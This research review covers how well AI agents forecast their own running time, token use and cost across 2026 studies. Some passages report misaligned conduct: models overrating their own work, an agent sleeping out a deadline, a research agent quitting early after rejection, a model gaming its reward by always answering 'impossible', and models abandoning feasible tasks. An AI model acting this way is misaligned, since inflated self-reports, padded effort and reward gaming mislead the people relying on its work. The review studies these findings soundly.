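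Opus 5's modest grades for its own work don't necessarily mean it judges that work better. Its reported test score was 96.8%, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. The reported scores were 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 65% for Opus 4.8 and 61% for GPT-5.5. If the 20% means percentage points and these scores come from the same runs as the grades, each of the four models gave itself an average grade of roughly 80 to 90. Most of the change from overrating to underrating would then come from better programs rather than different grades.

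The questions also differed. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to grade themselves before stopping, from their "own sense of effort", whereas Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered "How well did you do?" in a separate turn, which might have prompted more doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol still overrated itself. Both newer models recognised that their attempts to rebuild PHP, a programming language, had gone badly, but they lowered their grades only to about 70, when the programs had passed 7% and 14.5% of the tests.

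## Can an agent estimate how long a task will take?

An agent can estimate roughly how long a task will take it, but it usually overestimates. In a large test from October 2026, three leading agents' estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. The estimates rose roughly in step with the actual times, which earlier studies had not found.

### What a model can know about time

Models are trained on a lot of text about how long work takes people. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had a model estimate how long people would need for 34 tasks. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of people's own. Anthropic also reports promising accuracy when Claude estimates how long software tasks take people.

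A model has much less information about its own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a prompt can include the current time, but the model can't observe how fast it generates text or how long it has been generating it. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer. Some providers now offer the same model at several speeds.

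Agents have to allow for their tools as well. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time for N steps as

total time = Σ (generation time at step i + tool time at step i), for i from 1 to N.

An agent doesn't know in advance how much time it will spend running tools or generating text, and the balance between them varies. Running tools took 54% to 73% of the time in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), while *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that generating text took more than 80% of the time when agents rebuilt programs from scratch.

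### Sixty-eight short tasks

In March 2026, Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 tasks such as writing a haiku, summarizing a document or coding a small program. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. Before doing each task, each model estimated how many seconds it would take.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation of estimate and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
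| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The overestimates of four to seven times reported in the paper's summary apply only to the two GPT models. More than half of the estimates by the two open models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, were too low. Their average ratios of estimated to actual time were still above 1 because a few estimates were far too high.

GPT-5's median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 7.8 at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 at its highest. Garikaparthi attributes the drop to longer completion times rather than better self-knowledge. More reasoning makes the task take longer, which brings the actual time closer to an estimate made on a human timescale.

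A model that gets the scale wrong might still correctly predict which of two tasks will take longer. On random pairs the models were nearly always right, but one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore built 26 harder pairs, on which the models scored between 46% and 58%, about chance. In 11 of these pairs, the task with the higher difficulty label took less time. GPT-5 got only two of the 11 right, and Garikaparthi concludes that it based its answers on apparent difficulty.

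That conclusion rests on very little data. A model that was guessing would score this low 3.3% of the time, but with four models tested, the chance that at least one would is about 12%. The other three scored 45% to 55%. Several of the pairs were almost ties, such as 8.3 seconds against 8.4, and in one pair the task labeled easier was faster on average. The pairs were also chosen because difficulty is misleading about time in them, so a model that judges time by difficulty would fail on them even if that method works well on most other pairs, as the results on random pairs suggest it does.

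The models were no better at estimating afterwards how long a task had taken. GPT-4o estimated an average of 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds, and GPT-5 estimated an average of 32 seconds for tasks that took 19 seconds.

Garikaparthi also gave the two GPT models six longer jobs with tools, such as building a web page or debugging a project. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, after estimates that were 6 to 26 times too high. GPT-4o overestimated by factors of 11 and 15 on two jobs that took about 10 seconds, but its estimates for the other four were 0.4 to 2 times the actual time. Those four runs all lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a ten-minute limit ended them. GPT-4o later estimated that each had taken about half a minute or less.

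### Coding agents on longer work

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* tested how well agents forecast their running time in two harnesses that programmers use, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The 235 tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to research projects. Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of about three, and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about seven. Both were least accurate on short tasks, and some forecasts for tasks lasting hours were about right.

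Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published the full study, *AgentTime*, in October 2026, with a revised list of 222 tasks and two newer models. They removed the benchmarks' time limits and measured how long each agent worked before it stopped on its own. The forecasts came from separate sessions, so they couldn't influence the work.

| Agent | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast ÷ actual time | Typical error |
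|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 min | 83% | 3 | 3.8× |

Both averages are geometric means. A forecast of double the actual time and a forecast of half the actual time cancel out in the ratio, but each counts as a miss by a factor of two in the typical error.

This overestimation of task time is the opposite of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. However, agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use.

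GPT-5.6 Sol's time estimates were about seven times too high in August and about three times too high in October. Part of the drop may be due to a change in the tasks. Exam questions, which are short, made up a third of the August list (78 of 235) and less than a quarter of the October list (52 of 222). A single ratio therefore reflects the mix of tasks as much as the agent's forecasting ability.

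A steady overestimate is also easy to correct. If Sol's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing all of its forecasts by three would reduce its typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable's. Such a curve would put 82% of Sol's original forecasts too high, close to the 83% observed. This correction can't remove the remaining error, which differs from task to task.

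It is less clear that a model can make the correction itself. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off its estimate was on one task, and its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. But the comparison used only five tasks before the feedback and five different ones after it. Garikaparthi recommends that developers log how long each type of task takes and use those records instead of the model's estimate.

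### How a constant guess can look accurate

In an early experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs from ProgramBench and state a time estimate in the first line of their output. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. An average prediction close to the average actual time doesn't show that an agent can tell long tasks from short ones.

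Opus and GPT-5.5 both guessed around an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus looks much better calibrated because it happened to take about that long, which put 64% of its estimates within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. On runs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated about as much as GPT-5.5 did.

To detect this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

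log(forecast) = α + β × log(actual time) + error.

The slope β measures how much the forecasts respond to the length of the task. It is 0 if an agent gives the same forecast every time, and 1 if its forecasts double whenever the actual time doubles. A slope of 1 doesn't mean the forecasts are right, because an agent that always predicts three times the actual time also has a slope of 1.

The slope was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. At 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long. GPT-5.5's runs all lasted between 5 and 38 minutes, so a lower, constant guess could have been fairly accurate.

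The slopes were much higher on the 222 tasks, at 0.89 for Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. The newer models may be better at judging length, but these tasks also differ more from one another. An agent could get a slope near 1 by giving the same estimate for every exam question and a much larger one for every programming project, without knowing which projects would take longest. ProgramBench is a harder test because its tasks are all of one kind. Calculating the slope separately within each benchmark would show whether the newer models can tell which tasks of the same kind will take longer.

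More information about a task didn't reliably help either. On ProgramBench, giving Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the documentation, or letting them try the program first, didn't improve the calibration of their forecasts. Sol then predicted longer times, which made its forecasts worse.

### The harness changes the running time

Opus 4.8 took almost five times as long as GPT-5.5 on the ProgramBench tasks, although the two models generate text at similar speeds and passed similar shares of the tests. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* attributes much of the gap to the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, but Fable 5's forecasts differed by no more than 20% between the two harnesses. If the running time differs between harnesses, a forecast that ignores the harness will be wrong in at least one of them.

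In the October study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 and Astra in each other's usual harness on 34 tasks and told them to work for a set time. Fable usually took about 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code, so Claude Code doesn't slow every model down. Astra took only 1.07 times as long in Claude Code as in Codex. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may explain some of the difference.

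### Whose time does the model estimate?

Agents might overestimate because they are giving the time a person would need. To test this, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". The models answered in 4,100 fresh sessions, without doing any of the work.

Fable's estimates for a human professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent". These differences are much larger than the effect of trivial changes in wording, such as replacing "complete" with "finish", which changed the estimates by about 10%.

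The models therefore don't simply quote human times, but they may start from them and adjust too little. If Fable estimates that a person would need four times as long as it would, and its estimate for itself is three times the actual time, then its estimate for a person is about 12 times as long as it actually takes. The same calculation gives about 20 times for Sol.

The size of the adjustment fits this explanation too. Neither model expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, where the overestimates were worst, but both expected to be roughly ten times as fast on long ones. For LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, about two years of full-time work. Both models expected people to be faster at operating a computer through its screen.

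None of this proves that human durations cause the errors. When Fable explained its estimates for itself, it listed technical steps and never mentioned that it was an AI. Asking for estimates in minutes may also have contributed on short tasks, because a model that answers in whole minutes will overestimate a 20-second task by at least a factor of three. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because GPT-5 overestimated just as badly when Garikaparthi asked for seconds.

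### Remembering with and without a clock

Recalling how long a task took should be easier than predicting it, because the record of a run contains many clues. Test software prints how long it ran, and file listings and logs include timestamps. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found such clues in every transcript they examined.

To see how much agents rely on them, they had each agent estimate the length of its own finished runs on 23 tasks under five conditions:

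- The agent continued the finished session and had a tool that gave the elapsed time.
- It continued the session with its ordinary tools.
- It continued the session with all tools disabled.
- The model received a reconstructed transcript, outside the harness and without tools.
- It received the reconstructed transcript without timestamps or other clues about time.

With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. They changed little across the next three conditions but became much worse without the clues. The last column below excludes the ten tasks from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

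| Agent | Typical error with clues | Without clues | Without clues, GPQA left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 1.4× | about 2.6× | 2.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1.0× | about 2.6× | 1.4× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.07× | 5.4× | 1.7× |

The results probably overstate the importance of timestamps, because the researchers removed the model's encrypted reasoning along with the timing clues. Most of the work on a GPQA exam question is reasoning, so the model lost the main record of what it had done, which may be why its errors there were so large. On the other tasks, the agents could still tell roughly how long they had worked.

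Transcript length is one remaining clue to running time. In an earlier set of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code, slightly better than the agents' own estimates after the run (0.86). In Codex both correlations were much lower, at 0.52 and 0.48. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that the agents' estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with running time after adjusting for transcript length, which would mean that the agents use other information too. According to the later paper, the correlations don't settle whether they do. The event count is known only after the run, so it can't replace a forecast.

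Agents may also copy each other's estimates. In AI Village, a project in which several agents work together on computers, an agent that had seen another's time estimate usually gave a figure within 2 minutes of it. In comparable cases where the agent hadn't seen the other's estimate, the gap was 19 minutes.

Agents check the clock when they recognize that they need to. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), users returned to a conversation after a long break. Four reasoning models checked the clock in 93.5% of their replies when the user's message didn't give the date, and in 18% when it did. A fifth model checked it only once in 42 replies. The test was about the date, though, and an agent may not realize that it also needs a clock to know how long it has been working.

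### Working to a deadline

An agent that can check a clock may be able to finish on time without forecasting well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by telling agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a set time, from one minute to 60 hours. Each task had three versions with different set times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
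|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

Astra came much closer to the requested times than to its own forecasts, which were typically off by a factor of 2.9. It probably does this by checking the clock as it works rather than planning how long the work will take. Fable often checked the clock too late. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time, started counting from then, and answered after 15 minutes.

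Fable's low score reflects both poor timekeeping and a tendency to stop when it considered the task done. When asked to work 16 times as long, it ran about 8 times as long on open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve, but only about 1.6 times as long on everything else. Stopping early often didn't lower the score, since all three agents scored the same with the longest request as with the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks.

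An agent that finishes on time also may not have worked the whole time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that involved tools. In 11, the agent was still doing new work near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up.

Short deadlines are harder to meet because the agent has to cut back its reasoning. Ma and colleagues gave models 75% of the time they normally took to answer a question, along with a tool that reported the elapsed time. On AIME, a mathematics competition, five existing models finished between 30% and 33% of the problems on time. Some of the models rarely used the tool.

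Ma and colleagues then trained the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, first on examples that met their time limits and then with a reward for meeting them. Late answers received no reward, and correct answers received slightly more if they used most of the available time. The share of answers finished on time rose from 30% to 53%, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 33%. When training rewarded correct answers regardless of time, only 33% finished on time.

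An agent may know how much time it has left and still not act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The software counted speaking time at 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest was told the limit only at the start, 4% of negotiations ended in a deal. When it was shown the remaining seconds at every turn, 32% did. At least 98% succeeded when the limit was on the number of turns instead, so the model could negotiate well enough to reach a deal.

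Replacing the countdown with a reminder to act with urgency worked even better, although the reminder didn't include the time left. Telling agents to work out the remaining time themselves raised the share of deals from 2% to 36% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with that instruction than without it.

On long projects, agents may stop well before a deadline. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that could check the clock and their budgets at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. The study suggests that agents don't know how much they can do in a few hours because they learned from human data. An agent that expects a revision to take days would see little point in starting one with seven hours left. But an agent that stops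 when it considers the work done, as Fable usually did, would also stop early, and two projects are too few to show which explanation is right.

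## Can an agent estimate the steps, tokens or money it still needs?

Agents are poor at forecasting how many tokens they will use. They usually underestimate tokens and usually overestimate time. In a test on 500 coding tasks, no model's advance forecasts had a correlation above 0.39 with its actual token use. Agents that forecast again during a run have more information, but most of the ranges they give still miss the true amount.

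### Forecasts for 500 coding tasks

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether coding agents can predict their own token use. Each of eight models attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

Before making a forecast, the agent could look through the code and run the existing tests, but it couldn't write a fix. It then estimated how many tokens it would read (input) and write (output) in each phase of the job. The prompt included a worked example of an estimate for a different bug.

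The highest correlations between forecast and actual use were 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, and 0.38, for Kimi K2's input tokens. At 0.39, a straight line fitted to the forecasts would explain about 15% of the variation in actual use. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the others. Every model underestimated how many tokens it would use, especially input tokens, and the input forecasts stayed low even for tasks that used millions.

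The worked example ended with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have influenced the models' answers, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without it. They used only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 because most of the other models stopped following the instructions when the example was removed. The underestimates got worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example therefore didn't cause the low forecasts, and it may have raised them.

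Forecasting also uses tokens. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many. Both forecast at least as well as the first two models. A forecast that costs a third as much as the task saves money only if people often decide not to start an expensive run because of it.

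### Why input tokens are hard to predict

Most of the tokens an agent uses are input tokens, because the model processes the whole conversation again at every call. If an agent opens a 10,000-token file at step 5 of a 40-step run, the file is included in the remaining 35 calls and adds 350,000 input tokens. Opening the same file at step 35 adds only 50,000. To forecast its input tokens, an agent has to predict which files it will open, when it will open them and how many steps will follow. A message the agent writes counts once as output and then as input at every later call.

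Allowing for the lower price of text that the provider has cached, the cost of a run is roughly

cost = new input × p₁ + cached input × p₂ + output × p₃,

where the p's are prices per token. For GPT-5, Bai and colleagues list $1.25 per million new input tokens, $0.125 per million cached ones and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the file opened at step 5 costs 5.5 cents, as much as writing 5,500 tokens. An output token costs 80 times as much as a cached one, but an agent reads so much cached text that this can still be the largest part of the bill. When Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item in every phase of the work. The sudden jumps in cost came when the agent added something new to the conversation, for example by opening a file or running tests.

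### How much the cost of one task varies

Even the best possible forecaster would sometimes be wrong, because the same agent can spend very different amounts on the same task. In the most extreme case that Bai and colleagues report, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. On average, though, the most expensive of a task's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. That ratio would grow with more runs, because an extra run can widen the range but never narrow it. The more expensive tasks also varied more from run to run.

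A twofold spread between runs of the same task is too small to explain a correlation as low as 0.39. If four runs use 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 million tokens, a forecast of one million is off by at most about 43% for any of them. Token use varies much more between tasks, with the highest-use task averaging about 7 million more tokens than the lowest. Bai and colleagues also averaged the four runs of each task, which reduces the effect of chance.

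The more expensive runs weren't clearly more successful. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run of a task to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents viewed and edited the same files more often. An agent that expects to work efficiently would leave this repetition out of its forecast.

Knowing how hard a task is for people helps only a little in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each task, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.32 with token use. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A good forecast also has to account for the model, since Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same tasks.

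### Asking again at every step

In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues asked a model for a new forecast after every turn of a recorded run. The model also saw the tokens used so far and the limit. It had to either give a range for what was still needed or declare the task impossible within the limit.

On runs that succeed, the score rewards narrow ranges, but only if they contain the true value. If a run uses 1,000 more tokens, a predicted range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 1,100 to 1,500 is just as narrow but scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000. Answering "impossible" also scores 0, because the run succeeded.

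The study used four kinds of task:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1, questions that require several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, the coding tasks, with up to 160 turns.
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics supplier that has to reach a cash target within limits on spending, weeks and storage space.

The table gives the share of ranges that contained the true value and, in brackets, the share of tasks the model solved. Warehouse has no separate measure of success.

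| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% (72%) | 23% (76%) | 46% (56%) | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% (69%) | 37% (71%) | 45% (52%) | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% (69%) | 21% (54%) | 9% (39%) | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% (58%) | 21% (68%) | 36% (35%) | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% (33%) | 0% (35%) | 11% (7%) | 17% |

Most ranges in *BAGEN* missed, and for every model on every kind of task, more of the misses were too low than too high. The prompt may have lowered the hit rates, because it asked for ranges "as tight as possible" without saying how often they should contain the true value. The models also had little or no room to reason, so more thinking might have improved their ranges. But agents also miss too often when the target is explicit. In tests reported in *TokenCast*, ranges meant to contain the total 90% of the time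 did so 53% of the time at the start of a task.

The hit rates are safer to compare than the average scores, which are harder to interpret. A range can score at most 1, and a miss scores 0, so the average score can't be higher than the hit rate. Yet Lin and colleagues report an average score of 0.313 and a hit rate of 8.8% for Gemini on Sokoban, so the two figures must use different cases or different formulas.

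Warehouse is the only one of the four that tests forecasts of money. Lin and colleagues compared the agents with simple extrapolation, which assumes spending continues at the average rate so far. If a business has spent $200,000 in 4 of 12 turns, extrapolation predicts another $400,000. The agents usually forecast storage space better than this method did, especially early on, but the results for money were mixed.

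The Warehouse prompts also revealed part of the answer. Where success was possible, Lin and colleagues set the time limit to exactly what the recorded run used, and the spending and storage limits to between 100% and 120% of what it used. Early in the run, an agent could get close to the true remaining amount by subtracting what it had used so far from each limit. Someone who sets a budget before the work starts doesn't know what the run will use, so their limits can't help an agent as much.

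### Do better agents make better forecasts?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to do a task is only weakly related to the ability to estimate the resources it needs, with a correlation of about 0.35. But they report this figure for three different pairs of measures. In the introduction, it is the correlation between task success and the share of predicted ranges that contain the true value. In the results, it is the correlation between task success and feasibility prediction, which is how well a model tells runs that can finish within the limit from those that can't. A later passage gives the same figure for ranges and feasibility prediction.

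Recalculating from their published results settles which pair fits. Leaving out Warehouse, which has no success rate, 15 combinations of model and task remain.

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Task success and ranges containing the true value | 0.44 |
| Task success and feasibility prediction | 0.45 |
| Ranges containing the true value and feasibility prediction | 0.35 |

The figure of 0.35 therefore fits only the comparison between the two kinds of forecast. That comparison doesn't involve task success, so 0.35 is the wrong number to cite for the conclusion that better agents don't necessarily forecast better. The correlation between task success and accurate ranges, 0.44, is also very uncertain because there are so few combinations. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.1 to 0.8. Most of the correlation comes from Qwen3-235B, which was weak at both the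 tasks and the ranges. Without it, the correlation is about −0.06, so the conclusion still holds among the four stronger models.

Models that were good at one kind of forecast could be bad at another. On Sokoban, Gemini was the best at identifying puzzles it would fail, but on puzzles it solved, its predicted ranges almost never contained the true value.

### Late alarms and early stopping

On runs that failed, the models in *BAGEN* still predicted that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts turned sharply pessimistic only in the last 20% of the budget. Later forecasts weren't always better. Gemini's feasibility predictions on Sokoban were much better over the whole run than at the first turn, but Qwen's on SWE-bench were worse.

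Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have cut the tokens used in failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures are averages, and the results differ greatly between tasks. In the table, a false alarm is an "impossible" answer during a run that would have succeeded.

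| Model | Saved: SWE-bench | Saved: Search-R1 | Saved: Sokoban | Saved: Warehouse | False alarms: Warehouse | False alarms: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 20% | 0% | 31% | 91% | 176 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 4% | 11% | 42% | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 0% | 28% | 74% | 69 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 0% | 48% | 71% | 61 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 19% | 13% | 85% | 189 | 1 |

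Warehouse produced the largest savings for every model, and 97% of all false alarms. However, Lin and colleagues created its failures artificially, by taking finished runs and choosing cash targets and limits that those runs would have missed, sometimes by a factor of two. The agent had never tried to meet those targets or limits. Spotting such a mismatch may be easier than noticing that a real attempt has gone wrong.

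Stopping early was also more harmful in Warehouse than the averages suggest. GPT-5.2 gave at most ten forecasts per run, so its 176 false alarms must have come from at least 18 runs. Only 64 of the Warehouse runs could succeed, so the rule would have stopped at least 28% of them. The published false-alarm rate is 13.8%, but this appears to be a share of the forecasts from all runs, including those that couldn't succeed. Among forecasts from runs that could succeed, the rate is about 28%.

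The results are more encouraging on SWE-bench, where no model raised a false alarm and warnings from four of the five would have saved 20% to 51% of the tokens spent on failed runs. Each percentage is based on 18 to 27 failed runs, so the exact figures could easily change. On Search-R1, most runs were too short for a warning to save anything.

### Training a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate remaining tokens in Sokoban. They first used supervised fine-tuning on examples with correct answers. This raised the model's accuracy at judging whether a puzzle could still be solved within the limit from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were possible, so guessing would have scored 50%. The lower initial score suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer before fine-tuning, and the researchers think it mainly needed to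 learn the format.

The ranges were harder to improve. Before training, 10.5% of them contained the true value. Fine-tuning on examples with moderately wide ranges raised that share to 37%, with the middle of the range typically off by 54%. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, raised the share to 47% and reduced the typical error to 28%.

Training can achieve more than the 47% that Lin and colleagues describe as its maximum. A model trained to give ranges of 1,000 tokens either side reached 97%, though the midpoints of those ranges were typically off by 183%. Ranges that wide are of little use when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens. The difficulty is giving ranges that are both narrow and right.

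Reinforcement learning alone made the model answer "impossible" every time, because this raised its reward without requiring it to learn to estimate. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, while a perfect range could earn up to 1.8. Always answering "impossible" was right half the time, so it earned 0.1 on average, five times the untrained model's 0.02.

With both stages of training, results on other tasks varied widely. On Search-R1, 57% of the ranges contained the true value, and their midpoints were typically off by 9%. In Warehouse, 79% of the ranges for spending contained the true value, though the model may have learned to use the limits in the prompt. On SWE-bench, the model gave a valid answer 53% of the time, and none of its ranges contained the true value. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score, so they learned little about estimating resource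 use in general.

### Too much time, too few tokens

An agent can overestimate how long a task will take and underestimate its tokens if it expects too few steps but thinks each step takes much longer than it does. Suppose an agent expects 20 steps of 60 seconds, and the run takes 40 steps of 10 seconds. It predicts 20 minutes for a job that takes under 7, which is three times too high. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and the agent processes the whole conversation again at each step, it predicts 420,000 tokens and uses 1.64 million, about four times as many.

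There is good evidence that models tend to overestimate time and underestimate tokens. Most of the forecasts of time that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected were too high, while every model in the two studies of token forecasts tended to guess too low. The time and token studies used different tasks and mostly different models. But GPT-5 overestimated time on Garikaparthi's short tasks and underestimated tokens on SWE-bench, so the contrast isn't only due to differences between models.

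The explanation based on steps is a conjecture. Part of the token error probably comes from rereading the conversation, since the forecasts in Bai and colleagues' study were furthest off for input tokens. But rereading can't be the whole cause, because the models' estimates were still too low when Lin and colleagues left repeated text out of their token counts. Those estimates must also have underestimated the number of steps or the amount of new text per step.

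Overconfidence about success could be one reason agents underestimate their token use. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. An agent that wrongly expects to succeed would therefore tend to forecast too few tokens. Overconfidence should also make its time estimates too short, so something else must be raising them. The agent may be drawing on human working times in its training data. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents may also rely on tool durations seen in training or on assumptions about how fast they generate text, but their experiments don't show which of these explanations is right.

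Agents might also forecast moderate numbers for everything, which would overestimate small amounts and underestimate large ones. This fits the token forecasts, which stayed low while actual use grew into the millions. It fits the latest time forecasts less well, because those rose roughly in proportion to the actual times.

Models also have trouble counting the tokens already in their prompt. *Context Language Models* (2026) gave three models prompts of different lengths and asked how many tokens each contained. The answers clustered around certain figures, possibly ones common in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. Adding token counts to the prompt helped, especially when they were placed near the question. Agents may therefore underestimate the tokens they need partly because they don't know how many tokens a piece of text contains.

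### Forecasting steps

Direct tests of whether agents underestimate the number of steps they still need are hard to find. *TokenCast* prompts the agent to estimate how many model calls remain, but scores only its token estimates. In Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment, agents knew how many of their 70 tool calls they had used, but they estimated their chance of success, not the number of calls they still needed. *DeltaTTG* (2026) does predict remaining steps, but it uses a separately trained model instead of the agent's own estimate.

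A model's internal activity contains information about how much of its current reply is still to come. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the number of remaining tokens from the activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it did better than simple statistical methods. When a model wrote "Wait", as models often do before correcting themselves, the prediction rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Increasing the activity that the probe had identified also made one model's answers longer. Unlike the length of a single reply, which depends mostly on the model, the number of steps in a run also depends on what the tools return.

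### Misjudging the room that is left

Agents also have to fit their work into a context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. Some models give up or cut their work short because they predict that they will run out of context, which researchers call context anxiety. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior in *Lost in Context* using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the largest one in the study, with 12 disks, needed at least 4,095. According to the paper, every solution fit within the models' limits.

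A panel of language models checked each answer for statements that the task was too long to complete. The table shows the share of failures in which the model gave up for this reason.

| Model | Failures from giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

When models expressed this worry, they overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, and when they didn't, they underestimated them by 19%. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when they expressed the worry, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up partly because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs.

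The measurements don't establish that order of events. The researchers asked for the estimates after the model had answered, so these weren't forecasts. They then compared each estimate with the tokens the model had used. A model that gives up uses few tokens, so even an accurate estimate for the full solution would look too high. The worry was also sometimes reasonable. If writing one move takes ten tokens, 4,095 moves take about 41,000, which leaves about 19,000 for reasoning under a 60,000-token limit.

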